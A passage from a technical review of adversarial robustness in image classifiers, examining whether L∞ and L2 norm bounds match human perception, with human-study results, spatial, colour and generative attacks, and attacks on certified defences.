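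Raising the threshold to 34 would cover the attack on the cat, but it would also permit noise on the panda at more than eight times the strength that people notice. Separate thresholds for the two photographs would not solve the problem, because people noticed a change to the large central square in the cat photograph at 12. Any L∞ limit high enough to include the first lynx at 20 also permits plainly visible changes to the square.

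L2 fails in the opposite way. When people first notice the changes, the small patch has an L2 size of 35 × √288 ≈ 594 and the large square has one of 12 × √30,603 ≈ 2,099. A limit just under 594 would cover every dangerous version of the patch without permitting a visible change of either kind. But it would also rule out shifts of the large square above about 3.4, although nobody notices them until they reach 12.

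The patch fooled the classifier even though Sen and colleagues chose it for its size and shape and did not design it to do so. The experiment used only one photograph and one model, so it doesn't show how often such a gap occurs.

Brightness is one reason why visibility varies so much. *GreedyFool* (2020), which describes an attack that hides its changes where people are least likely to see them, uses a standard formula for the smallest visible change at a pixel. With I as the highest brightness in a small window around the pixel, on the 0–255 scale, it is

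- 17 × (1 − √(I/127)) + 3, if I is at most 127;
- 3 × (I − 127)/128 + 3, if I is higher.

By this formula, the largest change that stays hidden is 20 in black areas, 3 in mid-grey areas and 6 in white areas. A change of 8 stays hidden only where the brightness is below about 63, and most photographs have areas both darker and lighter than that. The formula leaves out texture, which also hides noise.

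### How reliable the thresholds are

Three photographs are enough to refute the claim that some norm works for every image, since that takes only one counterexample, but they are too few to establish a typical κ.

The participants also had an easier task than a real inspector, because they knew that each picture had been altered and had seen the original a few seconds before. An inspector who sees only the altered version would probably notice only larger changes. This higher threshold would weaken the result for the panda, because more of the noise would go unnoticed, but strengthen the result for the cat, because the attack would work unnoticed over an even wider range.

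Letting people decide for themselves when a picture looks "just" different is also a problem because a cautious person waits longer than a bold one. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, had already used a stricter method that leaves little room for such differences. Their observers saw the original and the distorted photograph for one second each, in random order, and had to say which looked more distorted. After 120 trials for each distortion, the researchers set the threshold at the strength where the observer was right 75% of the time. They then calculated the ratio of the thresholds for two directions of equal L2 length, which is the same kind of ratio as κ. If L2 matched perception, the two thresholds would have been equal. With six photographs, and 10 observers in one experiment and 19 in another, they differed, and the difference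 was greatest when a simple model of the early visual system had chosen the two directions. Visibility therefore depended on direction under both methods.

Researchers had seen signs of this much earlier. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) estimated that changes became visible at an L∞ size of about 15 for the gradient-sign attack and about 100 for an attack that concentrated its changes on the object. These estimates came from looking at example pictures, not from a controlled experiment. At those sizes, both attacks changed each pixel by about 15 on average, so L1 looked like a reasonable measure at the time.

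### How often people notice perturbations of the usual size

Sen and colleagues measured the point at which people begin to notice a change. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked how often people recognise an attacked picture when they see it on its own. They recruited 330 people through the platform Prolific and showed them photographs from CUB-200-2011, a dataset covering 200 bird species. The participants first saw two examples, perturbed by 8/255 and 1/255, each beside a clean picture. They then judged 50 images one at a time as perturbed or not. These were ten photographs, each shown clean and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

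People missed most of the weakest perturbations but noticed more than half of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful.

The meaning of the 80% detection rate depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that people also called perturbed. Redgrave and Czajka plot this rate beside the others but give no figure for it and don't correct the detection rates. Forty of the 50 images were perturbed, so someone who always answered "perturbed" would have detected all 40. If people who saw nothing unusual still guessed "perturbed" 30% of the time, a detection rate of 80% would mean that about 71% had really seen the change. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for experiments on attacks without a norm bound, deals with this by collecting ratings of image quality and setting a margin of ±0.2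 within which an attack counts as imperceptible.

Other experiments at the same thresholds gave quite different rates. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested noise meant to protect photographs of faces from misuse by image generators. Volunteers had to pick the altered picture from a pair. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks vision-language models, people labelled 50 images, half of them altered.

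| Experiment | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Recognise altered bird photographs, shown singly | over half | over 80% | not tested |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | Pick the altered face from a pair (guessing gives 50%) | 35% | 61% | 88% |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | Recognise altered images, shown singly | not tested | 27% | 42% |

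The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the type of attack clearly matters. In a second test from the 2026 paper, ten people looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255, and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Since all 40 images were altered and everyone had to choose half, these figures only rank the attacks and are not detection rates. They show that attacks with the same L∞ limit can differ greatly in visibility. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also investigated this by measuring just-noticeable differences for several kinds of attack.

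The size of change people notice also depends on the kind of picture. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts examined physical examples of the attacks and voted on which noise was imperceptible. They accepted 16/255 under L∞, and 64/255 for an attack that also limited the number of altered pixels. The panel was small, but its L∞ limit is twice the size that most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants recognised in pictures of birds.

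Some researchers have become more careful about claiming that norm-bounded perturbations are imperceptible. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, contains perturbations limited to 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and its documentation states that it makes no such claim about any of them.

### What training against noticeable changes costs

Training a model against perturbations that people would notice lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Redgrave and Czajka measured this loss for several training methods, all using a threshold of 8/255. They then tested the models with AutoAttack at four strengths. The table gives the percentage of bird photographs that a ResNet50 classified correctly, with ε on the 0–255 scale.

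| Training method | Unaltered | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 34.6 | 27.8 | 22.2 | 13.4 | 4.6 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 53.2 | 44.0 | 35.3 | 20.9 | 5.6 |
| Sparing regions that people marked | 52.3 | 42.7 | 33.7 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| Sparing regions that a network marked | 57.2 | 44.0 | 31.7 | 13.7 | 1.6 |

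Standard adversarial training cut accuracy on unaltered bird images by more than half, and accuracy was only 4.6% against perturbations of the strength used in training. On the simpler images of CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell less, by 17 percentage points for one network and 10 for another. These figures don't show how much of the loss was due to the perturbations being noticeable, because Redgrave and Czajka trained no models at 2/255 or 4/255 for comparison.

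Their own method, shown in the last two rows of the table, leaves the important parts of each training image unperturbed. A map M has the value 1 where the image is salient and 0 elsewhere, and the trainer replaces each perturbation δ with δ · (1 − M). For the birds, the maps came either from outlines people drew or from a network, in which case they marked the smallest set of values that accounted for half of the total gradient. The idea is that adversarial training destroys details that are easy to perturb but useful for recognising the object, and that a model can keep these details if the trainer does not attack them. During testing, the attacker could alter the whole image.

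The method was more accurate than standard adversarial training on unaltered images for every network and dataset Redgrave and Czajka tried, but it often did worse against strong attacks. With network-made maps, accuracy on the birds at ε = 8 fell from 4.6% to 1.6%. On CIFAR-10, a larger network gained 2.2 points on unaltered images and lost 9 at ε = 8, although a smaller one improved at every strength. Giving up some accuracy at ε = 8 is sensible if people catch most attacks at that strength and miss most at 1 or 2, and Redgrave and Czajka use their human experiment to make this argument.

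It is less clear that the gain comes from sparing the salient regions. Friendly adversarial training, which uses the weakest perturbations that still fool the model, did slightly better on the birds than sparing the regions people had marked, both at every strength and on unaltered images. Another method in the comparison, PART, instead reduces the perturbation outside the important regions, and it too raised accuracy on unaltered bird images, from 34.6% to 46.7%. Part of the gain may come from training on weaker perturbations. The comparison did not include a model trained with random regions of the same size spared, which would have helped to test this.

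The method also does not match what people can see. Sen and colleagues found that people notice changes around the eyes sooner, which is a reason to allow smaller changes there. But setting the allowance to zero excludes changes to the bird that nobody would see, which adds false negatives. The models still had some robustness despite these exclusions, and their accuracy at ε = 1 was well above that of standard adversarial training.

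### Whether the effort is wasted

Sen and colleagues call noticeable attacks "fictitious threats" and say that defending against them wastes resources. This assumes that someone looks at each image, notices that something is wrong and intervenes before the model's output has any effect. When nobody does this, as in Borji's example of a system that checks millions of faces, a visible perturbation does as much harm as an invisible one.

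Even a good inspector may miss an attacked image if the attacker sends several. Suppose an inspector catches 80% of attacked images, the highest rate at 8/255 in the experiments above, and the attacker sends ten that all fool the model. If the inspector judges each image independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The attacker can exploit this only if getting caught the first time has no consequences, for example because the images come from different accounts.

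False alarms can make inspection impractical. If one image in a thousand is an attack and the inspector wrongly flags 10% of clean images, there are about 100 false alarms for every attack. The participants in these experiments were also looking for perturbations, whereas an employee who sees a grainy photograph may well assume the camera caused the grain.

Noticing an attack afterwards still has some value. Redgrave and Czajka point out that an operator who can see why a model failed can correct the mistake and learn from it, while a failure on a picture that looks normal remains unexplained. This is a good reason to prioritize small perturbations when people work alongside the model, but by the time they notice the attack, the failure at 8/255 has already happened.

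Researchers don't yet know how much protection human inspectors provide in practice. In *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) describe human analysis as relatively unexplored in research on adversarial attacks. They also warn that attackers can manipulate the explanation maps that analysts use to check which parts of an image influenced a model, so an attack may mislead both the model and an inspector who relies on the maps.

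## Harmless changes that fall outside the bound

The one-pixel shift and the recoloured patch on the cat are individual false negatives. Several attacks search families of such changes, and researchers have tried them on models trained or certified within a norm ball. *TaFD* (2026), which proposes a defence against mixed kinds of attack, calls these attacks semantic. They make structured changes that keep a picture's meaning, without a tight limit on the norm.

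A pixel norm compares each pixel value with the original value at the same position. Any change that moves the contents of a picture or alters many values together therefore produces a large distance, even if every shape stays intact.

| Kind of change | What the attacker adjusts | Why the norm is large |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | One angle and two offsets | Edges land on different pixels |
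| Smooth warp | A small displacement for each pixel | Pixels along edges take on their neighbours' values |
| Recolouring | One rule that turns old colours into new ones | Every pixel of a given colour changes |
| Change of style or attribute | Age, pose or lighting, through an image generator | The generator redraws much of the picture |

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, gave the attacker only three numbers to choose: an angle θ and the offsets δu and δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

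u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The new positions rarely fall exactly on the pixel grid, so the attack computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. It fills gaps at the border with black. The attack could rotate an image by up to 30° either way and shift it horizontally and vertically by up to about 10% of the image size each, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. A 30° rotation moves a pixel at the middle of one side of a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 8 pixels, so most of the picture no longer lines up with the original.

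With so few numbers to choose, an attacker can try a grid of combinations. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles, 5 horizontal offsets and 5 vertical offsets, which makes 775 versions of each image, and counted the model as correct on an image only if it classified every version correctly. The grid search reduced an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.8%, while following the gradient, the standard method inside a norm ball, left it at 62.7%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and offsets vary, and a gradient search gets stuck on them. Even ten random tries per image reduced accuracy to 20.1%, and they require no knowledge of the model's parameters.

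The table gives accuracy in per cent. The L∞-trained networks resemble those of Mądry and colleagues.

| Network | Unaltered | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, L∞ training | 98.7 | 88.0 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training | 80.2 | 58.3 | 6.0 |

On MNIST, L∞ training made the network more vulnerable to attacks that rotate and shift the digits, mainly because of the shifts. When the attacker could only shift the digits, the ordinary network was 89.8% accurate and the L∞-trained one 34.1%. When the attacker could only rotate them, both were a little over 70% accurate. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training raised accuracy by 3 points against the worst rotation and shift but lowered it by 12 points on unaltered photographs.

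A tilt of 30° is easy to see, so these changes are harmless only in the sense that the correct label stays the same. Engstrom and colleagues assume that people would still recognise the object, which is reasonable for most photographs of cats and trucks. A shift can also push part of the object out of the frame. To test whether this cropping caused the errors, they placed the photographs on a larger black canvas, where nothing gets cut off. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still fell to 6.6%.

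### Smooth warps

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move separately, so that the picture bends like a sheet of rubber. Their attack looks for the displacements that minimise

L_adv + τ · L_flow

L_adv falls as the model gets closer to giving the wrong label the attacker wants. L_flow adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, and τ sets the balance between the two terms. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel displaces every pixel equally, so L_flow is zero, even for the striped picture, where the shift has an L2 size of 99.5.

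People hardly noticed these warps. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 Mechanical Turk workers an original photograph and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the warped one 47% of the time, with a margin of about 2 points, where 50% would mean no preference. So a warp of this kind, unlike a 30° rotation, is also close to harmless by the standard of whether people notice the change.

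Xiao and colleagues also tested networks trained with PGD at the usual L∞ thresholds, 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10. Warps fooled three MNIST networks 28% to 50% of the time, while Carlini and Wagner's attack, kept within the threshold, succeeded at most 3% of the time. On two CIFAR-10 networks, warps succeeded 32% and 49% of the time, and Carlini and Wagner's attack 14% and 21%. Xiao and colleagues appear to have made the warps for undefended networks, then tested them on the defended ones. If so, these rates understate how often an attacker could succeed by targeting the defended networks directly.

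### Recolouring

An ordinary attack adds a separate amount to each pixel. Laidlaw and Feizi, in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), instead apply a single function f to all of them:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

In their colour attack, each xᵢ is the colour of one pixel. The attack works as follows:

- Treat every colour as a point in a three-dimensional space. Laidlaw and Feizi mainly use CIELUV, in which equal distances look roughly equal to people.
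- Lay a coarse grid over this space and assign a new colour to each grid point. A colour between grid points gets a blend of the values at the eight surrounding ones.
- Follow the gradient to find grid values that mislead the model, and clip them so that no colour moves beyond a fixed limit.
- Penalise the attack when neighbouring grid points move differently, so that similar colours change in similar ways.

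When an attack changes all pixels of the same colour in the same way, outlines and shading survive, so people tolerate a larger change. For example, brightening a whole photograph by 20 levels looks like a slightly longer exposure, but the L∞ size of the change is two and a half times the usual threshold of 8.

Laidlaw and Feizi tested this attack on CIFAR-10, along with L∞ noise of up to 8/255 and the warps of Xiao and colleagues. They targeted each attack at the network being tested. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also uses a norm bound. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

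| Training | Unaltered | L∞ noise | Recolouring | Warps | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, L∞ up to 8/255 | 84.8 | 30.6 | 50.6 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 53.6 | 59.2 | 26.6 | 5.7 |

L∞ training helped a good deal against recolouring. The L∞-trained network did better than one trained on the recolouring attack itself, which reached 45.8%. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that robustness carries over because both attacks change pixel values in place, whereas warps move features from one pixel to another. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, cite this kind of carry-over as a reason to keep working on norm balls. The recolouring results support their argument, but the MNIST results for shifts do not, so a defender has to measure the benefit for each kind of change rather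 than infer it from the score inside the ball.

Removing colour does not defend against the recolouring attack either. A network that converted every photograph to greyscale before classifying it was only 4.1% accurate under the attack, which can also change brightness.

### Valid certificates on wrong labels

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that an attacker who goes outside the ball can make a certified model misclassify an image and still issue a certificate for it. A user therefore can't rule out such failures by rejecting images that come without a certificate.

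One of their targets was randomized smoothing. This method makes many copies of the image it receives, adds random noise of standard deviation σ to each, and takes a vote among the labels. The more the copies agree, the larger the L2 radius within which the winning label provably stays the same. An attacker who wants a certificate must therefore find an altered image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label. This usually requires a perturbation larger than the certified radius, so Ghiasi and colleagues replaced the norm limit with three penalties:

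maximise L(θ, x + δ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s Dissim(δ)

C measures the average change in each colour channel, TV measures the roughness of the perturbation, and Dissim measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ. The weights λ set how much each penalty counts. Perturbations with low penalties are smooth and nearly grey, like a soft shadow across the picture.

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger average certified radii than natural images at all four noise levels. At σ = 0.5, for example, the average was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet, the averages were about the same at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 0.5 the average was only 0.38 for attacked images, compared with 0.61 for natural ones. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

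They also attacked networks with L∞ certificates from CROWN-IBP, a method that calculates how much a small change in the input can alter each layer's output. The table compares natural images certified with the correct label to attacked images certified with a wrong one. The figures are averages over 9 small and 8 large CIFAR-10 networks.

| Certified threshold | Networks | Natural images: correct and certified | Attacked images: wrong and certified |
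|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Small | 42% | 46% |
| 2/255 | Large | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255 | Small | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255 | Large | 29% | 33% |

(The paper's text gives about 15% for attacked images at 2/255, which contradicts its own table.)

On these networks, the attack's images received a certified wrong label slightly more often than natural photographs received a certified correct one, so a certificate did not indicate that an image was genuine. Ghiasi and colleagues rely on example pictures to show that the changes are hard to see, so there is less evidence that these perturbations are harmless than there is for Xiao and colleagues' warps.

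The certificates are all true, but they prove only that the label of the received image x′ is stable, not that it is correct. If the attacker started from an image x within the certified radius of x′, the two images must have the same label, which is the protection that Mangal and colleagues describe. The shadow attack avoids this protection by starting from an image outside that radius.

*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that certificates cannot distinguish clean images from attacked ones. It also uses certificates to guide an attack whose median successful perturbation was more than 10% smaller than that of similar attacks.

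### Edited faces

Recent attacks of this kind often use image generators. *STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) attacks seven face-recognition models that decide whether two photographs show the same person. It uses StyleGAN3, which generates a picture of a face from a list of numbers called a latent code. The attack first finds the code that reproduces a given photograph, then changes the code until the model no longer matches the face with another photograph of the same person. The attack still has a norm bound, β, but it limits the L2 size of the change to the code. A small change to the code can age the face, turn the head or move the light, which alters pixels across the whole picture.

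Shapira and colleagues also asked 181 people to judge pairs of photographs. The table shows how often the models and the people were right. The averages over the seven models use each model's published results on two collections of photographs, LFW (216 pairs) and VGG-Face (156 pairs).

| Limit β | Models, LFW | Models, VGG-Face | People, both collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99% | 99% | about 85% |
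| 1 | 93% | 81% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 73% | 57% |
| 2 | 74% | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 46% | 37% | 33% |

The models' accuracy falls steeply, but people do worse than the average model at every limit. At β = 3, people answered two thirds of the time that an edited and an unedited photograph of the same person showed different people. Borji proposed plotting accuracy against the strength of a change for people as well as for models, and here the comparison undermines the claim that the edits preserve identity. Some edits probably fool a model while leaving the person recognisable, but these averages don't show how many. Matching strangers' faces is also hard, as the 85% accuracy on unedited photographs shows. The attack is weaker evidence of false negatives than the warps, because many of its edits may have changed the correct answer.

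Shapira and colleagues also tested whether training on pixel noise helps against such edits. They trained one network on edited faces alone and another on edited faces with added L∞ noise of up to 24/255. Adding the noise changed accuracy against their attack by at most 1.2 percentage points in either direction. It raised accuracy by up to 9.3 points against DiffPrivate, an older attack that leaves fine pixel noise along with its visible edits. They did not train a network on L∞ noise alone. Instead, they cite a network trained against adversarial patches, which did up to 6 points worse against their attack than an undefended one. However, a patch is a different kind of change from small noise across the whole image.

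### What a defender may wrongly conclude

A certified accuracy of 60% means that the model provably keeps the correct label throughout the ball for 60% of the test images. Someone deploying the model needs to know the share of images for which it keeps the correct label under every change an attacker could make without changing how people label the image. The two figures are guaranteed to match only if all those altered images lie inside the ball, and a shift or a warp can move an image outside it. A defender may therefore mistake certified accuracy for accuracy against attacks in general. The error can be large, as the L∞-trained MNIST network's accuracy against rotations and shifts was 1.2%.

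*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make models secure, says attackers can exploit the gap between the security people perceive and the security a certificate delivers. Calling certified models robust to adversarial examples without qualification widens this gap. *Et Tu Certifications* warns that such unqualified claims can give a false sense of security to users who don't know the risks.

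Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, insist that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. If a paper claims robustness to L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, a successful attack of another kind does not refute that claim. They still consider such an attack useful research, because it can show that the defence has limited practical value.

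### The ball as a minimum test

Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, also give the best defence of norm bounds. They concede that the threat model is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well, but argue that a model that fails against norm-bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. A precise bound also makes a claim of robustness testable, because it defines in advance what counts as a counterexample. Mangal and colleagues similarly call robustness in the ball a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a single attack, arguing that a model that fails against the one-step gradient-sign attack cannot be considered robust in any meaningful sense.

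The reasoning is sound if a realistic attacker can make every change in the ball, along with many others. A model that fails inside the ball then also fails against that attacker, so the test can show that a model is unsafe. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with 0.0% accuracy under L∞ noise, has failed regardless of how well it handles rotations. The test can't show that a model is safe, because it doesn't cover the attacker's other options, so a network that passes needs further testing.

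The argument also doesn't justify ranking models by their scores inside the ball. On MNIST, a network trained to resist L∞ noise was less robust to rotations and shifts than a normally trained one. A ranking can carry over, though, as when TRADES did better than standard adversarial training both inside and outside the ball.

Some attackers cannot make every change in the ball. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the threat model is too strong in this respect, since it gives the attacker complete control over the input. A person who wears make-up in front of a camera cannot set each pixel to within a few brightness levels, so a failure under L∞ noise doesn't prove that make-up would work. The failure still reveals a fault in the model. Mangal and colleagues argue that a meaningless perturbation should not affect a prediction at all, and that a model whose predictions it does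 affect has learned something other than the concepts people use. Carlini and colleagues also give reasons to study robustness that don't depend on an attacker, such as finding rare failures that random testing would miss.

The minimum test also assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the ball. Carlini and colleagues state this assumption as the motivation for the usual definition, and Mangal and colleagues rely on it to prove that a model's certified accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy against any attacker who stays within the ball. Their proof starts from the share of altered images that the model gets right, where the model's label F(x + δ) equals the correct label F*(x + δ). It then replaces F*(x + δ) with F*(x), which is valid only if no allowed change alters the correct label.

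Mangal and colleagues consider the assumption mild, citing the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes, but those distances cover only images in the datasets. If the ball contains an image with a different correct label, a model is right to change its answer on that image, but the minimum test counts the change as a failure.

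## Changes inside the bound that alter the correct label

In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether allowed changes preserve the correct label. They asked people to name the digits and objects in images altered by amounts that researchers had treated as small.

### Altered images that mislead people

For each of three norms, Sharif and colleagues compared original images with two kinds of altered ones. One kind came from an ordinary attack meant to fool only the model, and the other came from an attack of about the same size meant to mislead people as well. Each participant saw only one kind of image. The table shows how often participants gave the original label.

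| Norm and images | Size of the change | Originals | Ordinary attack | Attack meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

(The paper's abstract gives 299 participants, but the groups in the revised full text, of 201, 99 and 99, add up to 399.)

A team member made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, slightly fewer than the ordinary attack. For the photographs, both attacks followed the gradient and used structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. The ordinary attack kept this measure high, while the misleading attack lowered it.

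The result was clearest for the digits, where the majority vote was wrong on every misleading image and participants were almost as confident as they were about the originals. On the photographs, their average confidence fell from about 4.4 to 3.0. Many of these pictures had probably become hard to recognise without clearly resembling something else.

The sizes for CIFAR-10 are large by current standards. The L∞ limit of 0.1, which Goodfellow and colleagues had used, is about three times the now common 8/255. Sharif and colleagues found no published limit for L2 and chose 6 by experiment, whereas a perturbation within the 8/255 limit has an L2 size of at most 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. They acknowledge that perturbations within lower thresholds might never mislead people, though some attacks on models would then fail too.

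### Invariance-based adversarial examples

The misleading images in that study were also meant to make the model drop the original label, whereas in an invariance-based adversarial example the model keeps it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the term in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns a photograph into 1,000 numbers that determine the classification and a much larger set that the final step ignores. They combined the first set from one photograph with the second set from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first photograph.

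This result was not limited to one unusual network. The network's error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of the standard network VGG19, and a gradient-based version of the attack had nearly the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152. Jacobsen and colleagues attributed much of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a model for finding enough evidence to predict the training labels but not for using the rest.

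Their definition sets no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this makes the attack trivial if one looks only at the model's final label. Any digit the model misclassifies as an 8 would count as an invariance-based example for every real 8. They therefore require that the altered image lie within ε of the original and that people be able to assign it to a new class.

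Making a classifier robust to small changes can cause it to miss changes that alter the correct label. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) describe a digit classifier that first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changes smaller than 0.5 rarely affect the prediction. But an attacker can add a stroke of brightness 0.49 that turns a 1 into a 4. People can see the grey stroke, but the first step removes it, so the prediction doesn't change.

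They also constructed a case where testing for one kind of failure misses the other. The points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier ignores 10 of the dimensions. Increasing the ignored coordinates moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without affecting the prediction. For a point on the outer sphere, an attacker can change the prediction while keeping the point on that sphere by shrinking the coordinates the classifier uses and enlarging the ignored ones. Each attack works from only one sphere, so testing with it alone finds no failures on the other sphere.

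### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues wanted label changes that fit inside the bounds used for MNIST. Their L0 attack consults no model and works as follows for an image of an 8:

- Take all training images of other digits and make many versions of each, rotated by up to 20°, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%.
- Find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, for example a 3 that lies almost exactly on top of it.
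- Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
- Copy every possible combination of clusters onto the 8, and use an image generator trained on digits to pick the result that looks most like a real digit of the new class.

The last two steps remove differences irrelevant to the class, such as a slightly longer tail, and halve the size of the change on average. Successful examples had about 26 altered pixels. The L∞ attack is simpler and moves every pixel towards the aligned digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

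Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a label other than the original.

| Images | Share with a changed label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L0 | 55% |
| L∞ up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ up to 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| L∞ up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ up to 0.4, handmade | 88% |

The L0 figure may be too high for the 70% agreement rule. Out of 100 images, the paper reports 55 with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107. The 2019 paper reports 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. It also reports 14 instead of 21 for L∞. The larger figures probably include images whose most common label changed without 70% agreement. Even the smaller figures are far above the 0% for unaltered digits, 98% of which got the same label from every participant.

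The gap between 37% and 88% shows how much the automated attack misses. The smallest change that alters the correct label is hard to find automatically, so a low success rate for the algorithm doesn't mean that a threshold is safe.

### How models labelled the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues ran six models on the successful examples and compared the models' predictions with the new human labels. One of the models, ABS (analysis by synthesis), classifies a digit by how well a learned model of each class can reproduce it. Another, Binary-ABS, does the same after converting each pixel to black or white.

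| Model | L0 (55 images) | L∞ 0.3 (21 images) | L∞ 0.4 (37 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Sparse Fourier defence against L0 changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, L2 up to 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The undefended network agreed with people most often in every column. The network trained against L∞ changes of 0.3 was 92% accurate by the usual measure against PGD attacks of that size, but it got none of the 21 relabelled digits right.

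The samples are small, and the comparison depends on the undefended network. In the 2019 paper, the undefended model agreed with people on only 54% of the L0 examples, slightly less than ABS and the L∞-trained network did, and on none of the L∞ ones. A second experiment by Tramèr and colleagues is more convincing because it kept the architecture the same and varied only the training threshold, from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger thresholds gave the new human label less often.

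Training also made networks less sensitive to label-changing perturbations larger than the training threshold. A network trained at 0.2 had little robustness to larger perturbations, with only 6% accuracy against PGD at 0.3, but it still did worse than an undefended network on digits whose correct label had changed under perturbations of 0.3 or more. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern even in networks trained below 0.1.

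### What the certificate proved

One of the models Tramèr and colleagues tested was trained with CROWN-IBP and had a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST for L∞ changes of up to 0.4. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked L∞ certificates from the same method using changes larger than the certified bound, whereas Tramèr and colleagues kept their changes within it. The model's labels matched the human labels on 63% of their 100 automated examples (60% in the paper's introduction) and on 12% of the 50 handmade ones.

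The proof is correct, and the model gave the original label to 96 of the 100 automated examples, as expected. But the proof guarantees only that the model outputs the dataset's label, and the people in the study no longer accepted that label for most of the handmade digits.

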